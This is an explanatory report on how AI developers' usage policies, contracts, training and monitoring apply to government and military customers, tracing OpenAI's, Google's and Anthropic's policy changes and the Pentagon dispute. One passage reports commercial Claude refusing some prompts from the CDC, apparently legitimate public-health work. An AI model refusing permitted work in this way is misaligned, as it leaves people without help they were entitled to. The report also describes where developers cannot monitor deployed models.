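# How AI developers' usage policies treat governments, militaries and allied states

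## What a usage policy is and how it reaches a government customer

A usage policy, or acceptable use policy, sets out what an AI developer's customers may and may not do with its models. The large developers publish these rules on their websites and apply them to nearly everyone, from students with free accounts to companies that build their own products on the models. The usual bans cover weapons, fraud, surveillance and election interference. They therefore cover some of what government customers' armies, police forces and intelligence services routinely do. Since 2024 most large US developers have loosened the rules for the US government, its military and its allies, often through contracts that the public cannot read in full. How far a rule still restrains an official depends on its wording and on how the official gets access to the model.

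### The companies and agencies

OpenAI makes the GPT models and the ChatGPT app, and Anthropic makes Claude. Google makes Gemini and rents out computing power through its cloud business. xAI makes Grok and now belongs to SpaceX, the rocket company. Meta makes the Llama models and lets outsiders download their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Reflection is a start-up that builds open-source AI, according to the German broadcaster DW. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Oracle run data centres that host other companies' models, and Nvidia supplies chips and some models of its own. Palantir sells defence and intelligence agencies data-analysis software that includes other companies' models.

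Most of the disputes involve the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the US government has also called the Department of War since September 2025. The department includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The General Services Administration arranges purchases for agencies across the federal government.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put technology from eight companies on its classified networks, which are closed networks for secret information. The *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. Some reports count seven because Oracle joined a few hours after the rest, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains.

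Anthropic is missing from the list. It had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for everything the law allows, and in March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated it a supply chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it can exclude the supplier's products from defence work. A federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in August 2026. A month later, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The appeals court applied a different statute, the Supply Chain Security Act, according to the case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

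### What the published rules contain

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who reach Claude through a cloud company or an authorised reseller. It bans some uses for all users, requires a qualified person to review the output in high-risk uses such as medical or legal advice, and sets guidelines for particular products, such as chatbots and services for minors. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have a similar list of bans, but allow customers to use the models for national security, law enforcement or intelligence work only if OpenAI has reviewed and approved the use.

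The developer alone writes these rules and can change them at any time, normally with a few weeks' notice. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced changes on 15 August that took effect on 15 September. OpenAI's changelog has fourteen entries since February 2021, the latest for a rewrite dated 21 October 2026 that took effect on 20 November. Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to the document.

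A customer who breaks the rules mainly risks losing the service. Anthropic may warn the customer, or slow, limit, suspend or close the account. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and lets users appeal. Losing access is a serious threat to a business that depends on the model, but much less of one to a customer who has a copy of the model on machines the developer cannot reach.

Developers' terms differ a good deal in how detailed they are. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI as they stood in November 2025. The researchers listed every clause in Anthropic's terms, checked the other four developers' terms against that list, added any clauses it lacked, and sorted the result into fifteen broad categories. Anthropic's terms had clauses in all fifteen, OpenAI's in thirteen, Google's in ten,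 DeepSeek's in eight and xAI's in seven. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had a category of rules on developing weapons or on surveillance and law enforcement. Google's rules were also hard to find, because it had separate terms for Gemini's developer interface, for Google's interfaces in general and for generative AI.

The counts favor Anthropic and OpenAI because the researchers drew the categories from those two companies' terms. An empty cell also doesn't mean that a provider permits the use. Google has no entry under surveillance, yet Davidson and colleagues mention a Google clause on tracking people without their consent, and all five providers ban illegal activity in general. The two longest texts have changed since. Still, the finding matters for military customers because Google and xAI both supply the Pentagon, and in late 2025 their public terms had the least coverage of the subjects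 where a military customer is most likely to face a restriction.

### Four layers of control

Four things limit how a government customer can use a model: the published usage policy, the customer's contract, the model's training, and monitoring backed by the power to cut off access. In Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three protections on the commercial version of Claude: the usage policy, training that shapes how the model behaves, and safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. For a government customer, the contract has to be considered separately from the policy because it can replace the policy's terms.

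A developer cannot change a contract without the other party's agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to agree on different terms with selected government customers, and those terms can outlast a change to the public policy. For example, OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) leaves existing agreements in force, along with any express permissions in them.

Training, by contrast, applies wherever the model is used and requires no monitoring, but it is imprecise. In 2025 the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The California court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or even negligence, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases AI models exclusive to US national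 security customers* (2025) reported that Anthropic makes separate models, Claude Gov, for national security customers, drawing on their feedback about their operational needs.

Developers usually monitor use with classifiers, which are smaller programs that score prompts and answers for signs of misuse, and with staff who review what the classifiers flag. Monitoring works only while the developer, or someone acting for it, can see the traffic.

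A contract can give the customer some control over the technical layers. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed in April 2026 to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Google's contract also gives the company no right to veto lawful operational decisions, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*.

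### Six routes to a government

The table sets out what remains of each layer on the main routes. A single deployment can combine several of them.

| Route | Published policy | Contract | Training | Monitoring and cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | Applies in full | Standard terms | Commercial model | Developer can detect misuse and suspend the account |
| Direct contract (OpenAI and the Pentagon) | Gives way where the contract differs | Negotiated with the agency | OpenAI says it supplies no model without safety training | OpenAI says it runs its own classifiers; it can terminate for breach |
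| Cloud reseller (Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud) | Applies | Terms with both the developer and the cloud company | Commercial model | Anthropic cannot see inputs or outputs, except for models it designates |
| Defence contractor (Claude through Palantir) | A version with fewer restrictions for Pentagon work | The contractor accepts the developer's terms and deals with the agency | Commercial or custom model | Depends on where the model runs |
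| Classified network (Claude Gov) | A version with fewer restrictions | Usually runs through a partner | Custom model | The system logs risk scores that Anthropic cannot read; Anthropic cannot intervene |
| Downloaded weights | Only what the licence carries over | The licence | Present on delivery, but the holder can retrain the model | None by the developer |

A government office that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Vertex, cloud services that rent out AI models, is still bound by Anthropic's policy. But Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* state that it has no technical access to customers' prompts or the model's answers there. The exception is "Covered Models", a class Anthropic designates itself, for which it may keep and review this data even if it had promised a customer otherwise.

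Claude reached the Pentagon by several of these routes at once. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* reports that Palantir offered Claude to intelligence and defence agencies inside its own platform, and AWS hosted it. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov through such partners. It was the partners who agreed to the usage policy, which the California court calls "a purely contractual limit" and which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Once the model was running, Anthropic could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It also could not send a correction as a software company would, because changing Claude means training a new model and replacing the old one. Its only remaining leverage was the contract and the supply of the next model.

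OpenAI presents its own agreement as the remedy for this. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deployment that runs only in the cloud, never on devices in the field, with OpenAI's classifiers switched on and security-cleared OpenAI engineers assisting. OpenAI argues that other developers had reduced their safeguards and relied on usage policies instead. The court's findings about Claude Gov support part of that claim, because the only monitoring left there was a log that Anthropic could not open. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI's arrangement does better, because the description is OpenAI's own and quotes only part of the contract. In its July 2026 principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI also accepts that its visibility in highly sensitive settings "may appropriately be limited".

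Developers have the least control over models whose weights customers can download. Meta has made Llama available to defence partners, and the Pentagon has an agreement with Reflection, which also makes open models. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on a closed network for as long as the hardware lasts and retrain it to remove refusals. The developer can attach conditions to the licence and sue over breaches it hears about, but it cannot recall the copy.

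### One request on two routes

Suppose an intelligence analyst has several hundred intercepted messages and wants a summary of who is planning what.

In the public Claude app, this breaks the rules. Anthropic's policy forbids tracking people without their consent by monitoring their communications, and the ban extends to "analysis of previously collected data". An aggregated or anonymised analysis might be allowed, but a summary of who is planning what is neither aggregated nor anonymised. The model may refuse, or a safeguard may block the answer. If neither happens, Anthropic's staff may still spot the pattern and suspend the account. None of this is certain, because messages with no sign of their origin look much like any other text that needs summarising. Still, all four layers (the policy, the model, the safeguards and the staff) are in place, and Anthropic controls them all.

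Suppose the same analyst had made the same request in January 2026 to Claude Gov, on a classified network and through a contractor's platform. The Pentagon's version of the policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, so the request would have been allowed if the messages were foreign. It would also have been ordinary, since Anthropic itself listed intelligence analysis among the Pentagon's uses of Claude. If the messages had instead come from a bulk collection of Americans' communications, the request would have broken the ban on mass surveillance of Americans, which stayed in the Pentagon's version throughout. But the system would only have logged a risk score that Anthropic couldn't see, without blocking the request. Unless the model's training led it to refuse, the analyst would have received the summary, and Anthropic would have learned of the breach only if the contractor, an official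 or a journalist told it.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon also restricts which agencies can use the system, regardless of what their messages contain. Under the March 2026 terms, an analyst at the NSA could not use it at all, because OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed that serving the department's intelligence agencies would require a new agreement.

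## Bans on military use and how they were removed

A developer can restrict military use of its models with three kinds of ban. A customer ban prohibits armed forces from using the models at all. A field ban prohibits all customers from using them for anything related to warfare. An act ban prohibits particular uses, such as designing a weapon, but allows armed forces to use the models for other work.

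In early 2024 OpenAI was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. A customer ban would have ruled this work out because DARPA belongs to the Pentagon, but a ban on designing weapons would not have affected it. It is unclear whether a field ban would have applied, since people can reasonably disagree about whether securing software for a defence agency is a military activity.

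The table compares old and new wording at three developers. Google's earlier text is the list of principles it published in 2018, and its later text is *AI Principles*. OpenAI's wording from before 2024 comes from The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

| New text | Old wording | New wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 10 January 2024 | No "weapons development"; no "military and warfare" | No harm to yourself or others, for example to "develop or use weapons" | Field ban removed, act ban kept |
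| Google, 4 February 2025 | No weapons or other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury"; no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Neither item; oversight to align with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | Two act bans removed |
| OpenAI, 29 October 2025 | The January 2024 wording, with legal clarifications | No "weapons development, procurement, or use"; no national security or intelligence use "without our review and approval" | Act ban spelled out, field subject to approval |
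| OpenAI, 20 November 2026 | The October 2025 wording | Same weapons ban; approval needed for law enforcement too; exceptions for approved partners | Approval rule widened |
| Anthropic, 12 November 2026 | From June 2024: no producing or designing weapons; no "battlefield management applications" | No designing, testing or operating weapons, including targeting software; no "battlefield management" | Act bans kept and extended |

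None of these texts contains a customer ban. OpenAI had the only field ban on warfare.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to help find targets by analysing drone footage with AI. Google supplied some of the technology. In April 2018 more than 3,100 of its employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the project. They also wanted a field ban, in the form of a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology", as The Washington Times (2018) reported.

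Diane Greene, who led Google's cloud business, defended the contract at a company meeting, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. More than a dozen employees then resigned, and over 700 academics joined a statement of support published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law. Google gave way and confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June 2018, Pichai published the principles.

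The employees had asked for a ban on warfare technology, but Google adopted a narrower ban on certain applications. Under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", it listed weapons, surveillance outside international norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. In the same post, Pichai promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

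It is unclear whether the principles would have ruled out Maven. Software that labels objects in drone footage is not a weapon, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how many steps lie between the label and the strike. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reasonably called the pledge vague. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* observed that Pichai did not explain how anyone would hold Google to its word. The principles also limited only what Google itself would design or deploy, while separate product terms bound its customers.

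The pledge lasted until 4 February 2025, when Google announced the revision in *Responsible AI*, a blog post largely about its annual report on AI safety. The post introduces three new "tenets" (bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress) but doesn't mention that Google had removed its list of banned applications. Bloomberg's reporters established the removal from screenshots of the old page (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). A spokesperson answered their questions by sending them the blog post.

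Google gave several reasons in the post. It said that AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and that governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks. It also said that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies that share their values should work with governments to support national security.

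The old wording already allowed Google to sell Gemini to the Pentagon for most kinds of work, because a model that soldiers and nurses use in the same way does not have injury as its principal purpose. As far as the principles go, the deletion newly allowed surveillance that breaks international norms and AI built specifically for weapons. The argument about competition and national security fits that change much better than the point about general-purpose technology, which is true but does not explain the deletion.

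The other two items on the old list remain in a weaker form. Google still commits to proceeding where likely benefits "substantially outweigh" foreseeable risks, and to using human oversight in line with international law and human rights. These commitments cover how Google makes decisions and leave it to judge each case. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes the revised principles as still guiding the company's work.

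### OpenAI's deletion of "military and warfare"

OpenAI made its change a year before Google and with less notice. It rewrote its policy page on 10 January 2024, and in that day's changelog entry it mentioned only clearer policies and more "service-specific guidance". The Intercept found that OpenAI had deleted the ban on military use and reported it two days later.

The old ban covered "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave weapons development and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept took this to exclude any official use by the Pentagon or another state's military. The wording also allows a narrower reading, in which the ban covered only military activity that might physically hurt someone.

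OpenAI's explanation changed as reporters pressed it. Its spokesperson Niko Felix first said that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, such as "Don't harm others". He would not say whether that principle covered all military use, but said that nobody, including the military, could use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property. In a later email he added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, citing DARPA. Army Technology published a fuller version of this statement, in which OpenAI argued that it was "not clear" whether the word "military" in its old policy would have allowed such projects.

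OpenAI could have resolved that ambiguity with one sentence permitting defensive cybersecurity, but it removed its general ban on military use instead. Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on the safety of autonomous systems who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, told The Intercept that the old text was clear and that the new one prioritized flexibility and legality. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, expected OpenAI to support military infrastructure while claiming to have nothing to do with weapons. She considered that position "disingenuous" because a weapon depends on the command and control systems around it.

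The new wording allowed a great deal of ordinary military work, such as helping analysts interpret data and writing software, according to The Information. The Intercept found custom versions of ChatGPT that US military personnel already seemed to be using for paperwork, and in 2023 OpenAI would not tell the outlet whether it would enforce the ban. The January 2024 revision may therefore have changed practice less than it changed the text, but it let OpenAI sign defence contracts openly.

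OpenAI has since added a rule requiring its approval for national security and intelligence work. The rule appeared in its usage policy of 29 October 2025, which also extended the weapons ban to procurement and named conventional weapons as well as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones. OpenAI's changelog again did not mention these changes, and described the update as "a universal set of policies" across its products.

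OpenAI was more open about the rewrite that took effect on 20 November 2026. It published the new policy a month ahead, with a changelog entry that mentions the approval rules and the company's national security principles. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which set out those principles in July, argues that democratic societies should be able to use AI to protect people, and that companies should help inform the hardest decisions about military AI but "not make them alone".

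OpenAI's current text requires human judgment and accountability over high-stakes decisions, "including the use of force". OpenAI is thus writing rules for customers who use force, three years after its policy prohibited warfare. It can also relax some restrictions for approved partners but does not list which ones, so the weapons ban may not be absolute either.

### Anthropic's bans on acts

Anthropic had no general ban on military use to remove. Its usage policy effective 6 June 2024 bars users from producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing weapons. It also bars them from tracking people's location, emotional state or communications without consent, and gives "battlefield management applications" as one example. Neither rule bars armies from getting help with supply, translation or planning.

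The same document did ban use in a whole field, law enforcement. Anthropic prohibited "any official local, state or national law enforcement application", except for back-office work and the search for missing persons. It did not exclude warfare, although the law enforcement ban shows that it knew how to write such an exclusion.

Anthropic's current policy still bars weapons development, in more detail than before. The ban now explicitly covers software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and the mounting of weapons on drones or other unmanned vehicles. The policy also still bans "battlefield management", but lists it among examples of tracking people without their consent, which makes the scope of that ban uncertain. A program that follows enemy soldiers around a battlefield clearly falls under it, but one that schedules fuel deliveries to the front may not. Anthropic has replaced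 most of the police ban with bans on acts such as predictive policing and recommending arrests. It adds that its rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry", which amounts to saying that it has no bans on types of customer.

Anthropic instead used contracts to allow defence work. In June 2024, its *Expanding access to Claude for government* described the first such terms, which let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns.

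### The partnerships, and the rules in force at the time

On 7 November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that they were bringing Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir, on a system accredited for secret information. Business Wire's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* lists the intended uses as processing large amounts of data, finding patterns, reviewing documents, and helping officials decide in "time-sensitive situations". Meta opened its Llama models to defence contractors at about the same time, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*.

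None of the uses listed in the announcement plainly broke Anthropic's June 2024 policy, which was then in force. Any customer could use the models for document review, and the exception for foreign intelligence allowed some analysis that the rule on tracking might otherwise have prohibited. It is less clear whether the policy allowed help with time-sensitive decisions. Such decisions can include choosing a target, which the announcement doesn't rule out, although the policy's ban on battlefield management would probably have applied.

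On 4 December 2024, OpenAI partnered with Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve systems that defend US and allied troops against drones. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called it OpenAI's most significant push yet into defence. The companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drones to help "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024).

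The old ban on "military and warfare" would have stopped this project under almost any reading, but the January 2024 wording made that arguable. Shooting down a drone may well count as using a weapon, although detecting and assessing one does not. Felix had also said in January that the rules barred destroying property, and OpenAI's policy made no exception for defensive weapons. The press release, reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), also lists "legacy manned platforms", meaning aircraft with people in them, among the threats, although the partnership was to focus on unmanned aircraft. The partnership is close to what Suchman had predicted: OpenAI would supply the perception and judgment around a weapon while its policy still banned weapons.

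On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million under each agreement but had not promised to spend that much. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. CDAO (2025) quotes the office's head, Doug Matty, on using commercial AI in "our warfighting domain" as well as in intelligence and business systems. Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement to build prototypes, some of them trained further on Pentagon data, and to help anticipate how adversaries might use AI.

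OpenAI had excluded warfighting eighteen months earlier, but by July 2025 it only had to keep its models away from weapons. Google had changed its position five months before July and no longer had to check whether each workflow directly facilitated injury. It could perhaps have taken the award under its 2018 principles, which would have required that check, since the announcement names no weapon. Anthropic was still working under its June 2024 policy and the exceptions to it.

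In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models for research, document formatting and the analysis of video and images. Google's Gemini was added first, followed by ChatGPT and Grok. OpenAI's October 2025 rule on national security use did little to restrain the company, because OpenAI itself grants the approval the rule requires. Google's participation is a large change from 2018, when its employees protested against analysing video for the Pentagon, though a general tool for office staff is quite different from a targeting project.

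### Why the bans went

Commentators and the companies themselves attribute the changes to money, China, the war in Ukraine and the change of US government. The order of events helps test these explanations. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, Anthropic added exceptions to its policy that June, the first two defense partnerships followed before the end of the year, and Google revised its principles in February 2025.

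Commercial interest is consistent with all of these dates. The Pentagon set up a task force on generative AI in August 2023, according to The Information, which described defence technology as a lucrative market that OpenAI's new wording could open. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they already considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contract law and slow procurement. A ban also leaves the business to competitors. Google's pledge had set it apart from Amazon and Microsoft, as *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* notes. But $200 million is very little for a company of Google's size, so if money motivated Google, it was probably the prospect of later and larger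 contracts.

Rivalry with China is the explanation closest to the companies' public statements. Google wrote about global competition without naming a country, and Anthropic wrote about democracies keeping their technological lead to guard against "authoritarian misuse". But the rivalry already existed in 2018, when Google made its pledge, and OpenAI did not mention it among the reasons it gave in January 2024. It can explain why executives and employees became more willing to help the Pentagon, but much less about why a company removed a particular sentence when it did.

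There is less evidence that the war in Ukraine led companies to remove their bans. Bowne names Russia's invasion as one of two events that shaped his research, and credits small drones and other modern technology with helping Ukraine to defend itself. The war may well have influenced the choice of anti-drone work for OpenAI's first large defence partnership, because drones had by then become central to modern warfare. But OpenAI kept its ban for nearly two years after the invasion, and neither OpenAI nor Google cited Ukraine when it changed its rules.

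The change of government could explain at most the timing of Google's revision. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out that the company revised its principles about two weeks after President Trump's inauguration, which Pichai attended. OpenAI's deletion, Anthropic's exceptions and both 2024 partnerships came while President Biden was in office. His administration wanted the technology too. In November 2023 his deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, called AI a key part of the Pentagon's plans, but warned that most available products were not yet mature enough to meet its ethical principles.

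On this evidence, growing demand from the Pentagon and the companies' wish to meet it best explain why they removed the bans. China gave them a public justification, and the new administration may have made Google's move easier. This ranking is based on dates and on statements the companies chose to make, so it could be wrong about their executives' motives.

### Why employees could not stop it again

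Employees' loss of leverage also matters, because their resistance made military work difficult for Google in 2018. When news leaked in April 2026 that Google was about to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, close to 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal, and about a thousand eventually did. Google did not retreat. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, said that many colleagues did not know about the contract, and that the closest the company came to a reply was a memo on responsible AI and military partnerships that did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement.

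Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, gave several reasons for the different outcome. Layoffs and cost-cutting have made technology workers easier to ignore, and companies hope AI may replace some of them. After Maven, she said, Google also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. Google could also point out that most of its competitors had accepted similar terms.

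OpenAI's staff and customers had somewhat more effect. The company's own Pentagon agreement earlier in 2026 led to dissent among staff, a boycott of ChatGPT and the resignation of at least one senior employee. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it, but did not withdraw from it. At Google, the DeepMind researcher hoped only that employees could use "the little leverage that exists" to make the company more open about its contracts.

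## Exceptions written for selected government customers

A government exception is a contract term that relaxes a developer's published usage policy for a particular government customer. OpenAI made defence work possible by deleting its general ban on military use. Anthropic kept most of its public bans and wrote exceptions to them, so its contracts are the best evidence of how such terms work and expand.

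### Anthropic's clause

A sentence near the top of Anthropic's usage policy allows the company to agree on different restrictions with some government customers, fitted to each one's "public mission and legal authorities". Anthropic must first judge that the contractual restrictions and applicable safeguards, taken together, are adequate to mitigate the harms the policy addresses. The June 2024 version of the policy contains an identical sentence.

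The policy does not define which customers qualify. It names no country, branch of government or type of agency, so in principle a city health department could get an exception, as could an army. The other party to the contract need not be a government, since the Pentagon's platform partners, such as Palantir, agreed to the looser terms for Pentagon work. Agencies without special terms get the ordinary ones. If they buy through a reseller, Anthropic's terms require them to follow the published policy and to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service.

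An agency's public mission is the job it exists to do, and its legal authorities are the powers the law gives it to do that job. Together they should keep an exception close to the agency's own work. An intelligence service could ask for permission to analyse intercepted messages, and a disease-control agency for help with dangerous pathogens, but neither would have grounds to ask for the other's exception. This limit is weaker than it looks because an agency's own lawyers are usually the first to decide how far its powers reach, and Anthropic probably has to trust much of their answer when the work is classified.

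Anthropic alone decides whether the safeguards are adequate. The policy does not provide for outside review or publication, and Anthropic earns money from the contracts it approves. On a classified network, Anthropic also has few safeguards to assess because it cannot read the monitoring log. The remaining safeguards are the model's training, the contract, and whatever oversight the agency has of its own staff.

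The clause also comes before the list of bans and doesn't require any of them to stay in force, so as worded, a contract could relax the rules on weapons, disinformation, surveillance or anything else. Anthropic is more open about its help for private researchers. Its current policy names two programmes with eligibility criteria, for cybersecurity and the life sciences, through which customers can apply to have the automatic blocks adjusted. These programmes change what the safeguards block, whereas a government exception changes what the policy forbids.

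### How the exception widened

Anthropic described its first exceptions in June 2024, when it put Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet on Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies. The exceptions allowed foreign intelligence analysis, including work to combat human trafficking, detect influence and sabotage campaigns, and warn of military activity early enough that diplomats might prevent it. All other restrictions stayed in place. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a rating in Anthropic's scheme for matching safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities.

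The Pentagon's terms were much wider by January 2026, according to facts that the US District Court for the Northern District of California treats as undisputed. The table compares them with the 2024 exceptions and with what Anthropic was willing to accept in its talks with the Pentagon that winter.

| Terms | Permitted | Still banned |
|---|---|---|
| Selected agencies, June 2024 | Lawful foreign intelligence analysis | Everything else in the policy, including disinformation campaigns, weapons design or use, censorship and malicious cyber operations |
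| Pentagon, January 2026 | Foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection, among other activities | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare; the court does not list any other bans |
| Anthropic's position in the talks, never signed | Most of what the Pentagon wanted under "all lawful uses" | The same two uses |

Two of the additions in the January 2026 terms are large. Analysis means working on material an agency already holds, while collection means obtaining new material, for instance by intercepting messages. The court does not say which kinds of collection the terms covered.

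In an offensive cyber operation, a state breaks into or disrupts computers that belong to someone else. Anthropic's public policy of June 2024 banned unauthorised access to computer systems, and the company said at the time that its ban on malicious cyber operations would apply to agencies too. Few people reading that announcement in 2024 would have guessed that it allowed hacking by the US military. Anthropic could answer that a lawful military operation isn't "malicious", so the terms never contradicted the announcement, and that reading is possible.

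It is unclear when the terms changed. In September 2025 the news site Semafor reported that Anthropic's policies still prohibited the Pentagon from using its models to make weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon and other security agencies already used Claude for operational planning and cyber operations, among other uses. In March 2026 Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the government, described Claude as suited to complex software projects for "offensive and defensive cyber operations" and to supporting military operations.

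The sentence in the public policy stayed the same throughout this period. The policy went through several revisions, which included new rules on hacking, but nothing in it showed that the Pentagon's terms had become less restrictive.

### Claude Gov and the disease-control agency

A contract that permits a use doesn't help the customer if the model refuses the work. Anthropic addressed this with Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security customers. Agencies were already using the models when Anthropic announced them in June 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) says that access is limited to people who work in classified environments, and that the models could be used for tasks from strategic planning to threat assessment. The models handle intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and certain languages and dialects better than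 Anthropic's ordinary models, and they "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

The announcement makes it sound as if Claude Gov refuses less often only because it has to handle classified documents, which a model trained for the public might reasonably refuse. In its court complaint, Anthropic goes further and says Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests that would be prohibited for civilians, such as those involving military operations, threat analysis or classified documents. Anthropic had a reason to stress this in court, where it wanted to show how far it had accommodated the Pentagon. Still, the two accounts are compatible, and the complaint gives a better idea of what the models are for.

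Anthropic says that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. According to the California court, the Pentagon and the cloud companies also run their own evaluations before the department approves a new Claude model for operational use. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and human answers. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these evaluations.

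An agency that uses the commercial Claude instead of a tailored model can meet refusals, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did in 2025. The court does not say what the CDC asked. A disease agency has good reason to ask how a pathogen spreads or why a treatment fails, and Claude may have refused because such questions can resemble those of someone planning an attack. Claude Gov, as first announced, would not have helped a civilian health agency that works outside classified systems. The court says that in August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration to supply it to all three branches of government.

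The government's lawyers repeatedly cited the CDC incident in the supply chain case. The court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved it. Anthropic said it acted "promptly", but an email from the contract talks, which ran from December 2025 to March 2026, called the issue "almost resolved", so the repair may have been slower than "promptly" implies. A slow repair would still be an ordinary supplier problem and not evidence of sabotage.

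### The 2025 dispute over surveillance by law enforcement

*Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025), published by Semafor on 17 September, reported that Anthropic had recently turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement. Two senior officials, speaking anonymously, told Albergotti that the company would not make an exception for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens, and that its rules limited the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The refusals were an obstacle for some contractors because, in certain cases, Claude was the only leading model cleared for top secret work.

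These agencies have legal authority to carry out surveillance, and it is part of their mission. They met the parts of Anthropic's clause that concern the customer, but the company still refused. An agency's legal authority is therefore not enough to secure an exception, which also depends on Anthropic's judgment.

The officials suspected Anthropic of enforcing its rules selectively for political reasons. There is little public evidence for this. Anthropic's policy already banned nearly all law enforcement applications in June 2024, when President Biden was in office, so the company did not create the restriction for his successor. It could still have applied the rule more strictly to the new administration, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing which requests it granted and refused.

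The officials' other complaint, that the terms were vague, is better supported. Albergotti noted that the policy did not define domestic surveillance in a law enforcement context. A month earlier, Anthropic had conceded that the exceptions in its law enforcement rules sometimes made it hard to understand what it permitted. It rewrote them and said that the new wording did not change what was allowed. The changes took effect on 15 September, two days before the officials' complaints appeared in the press.

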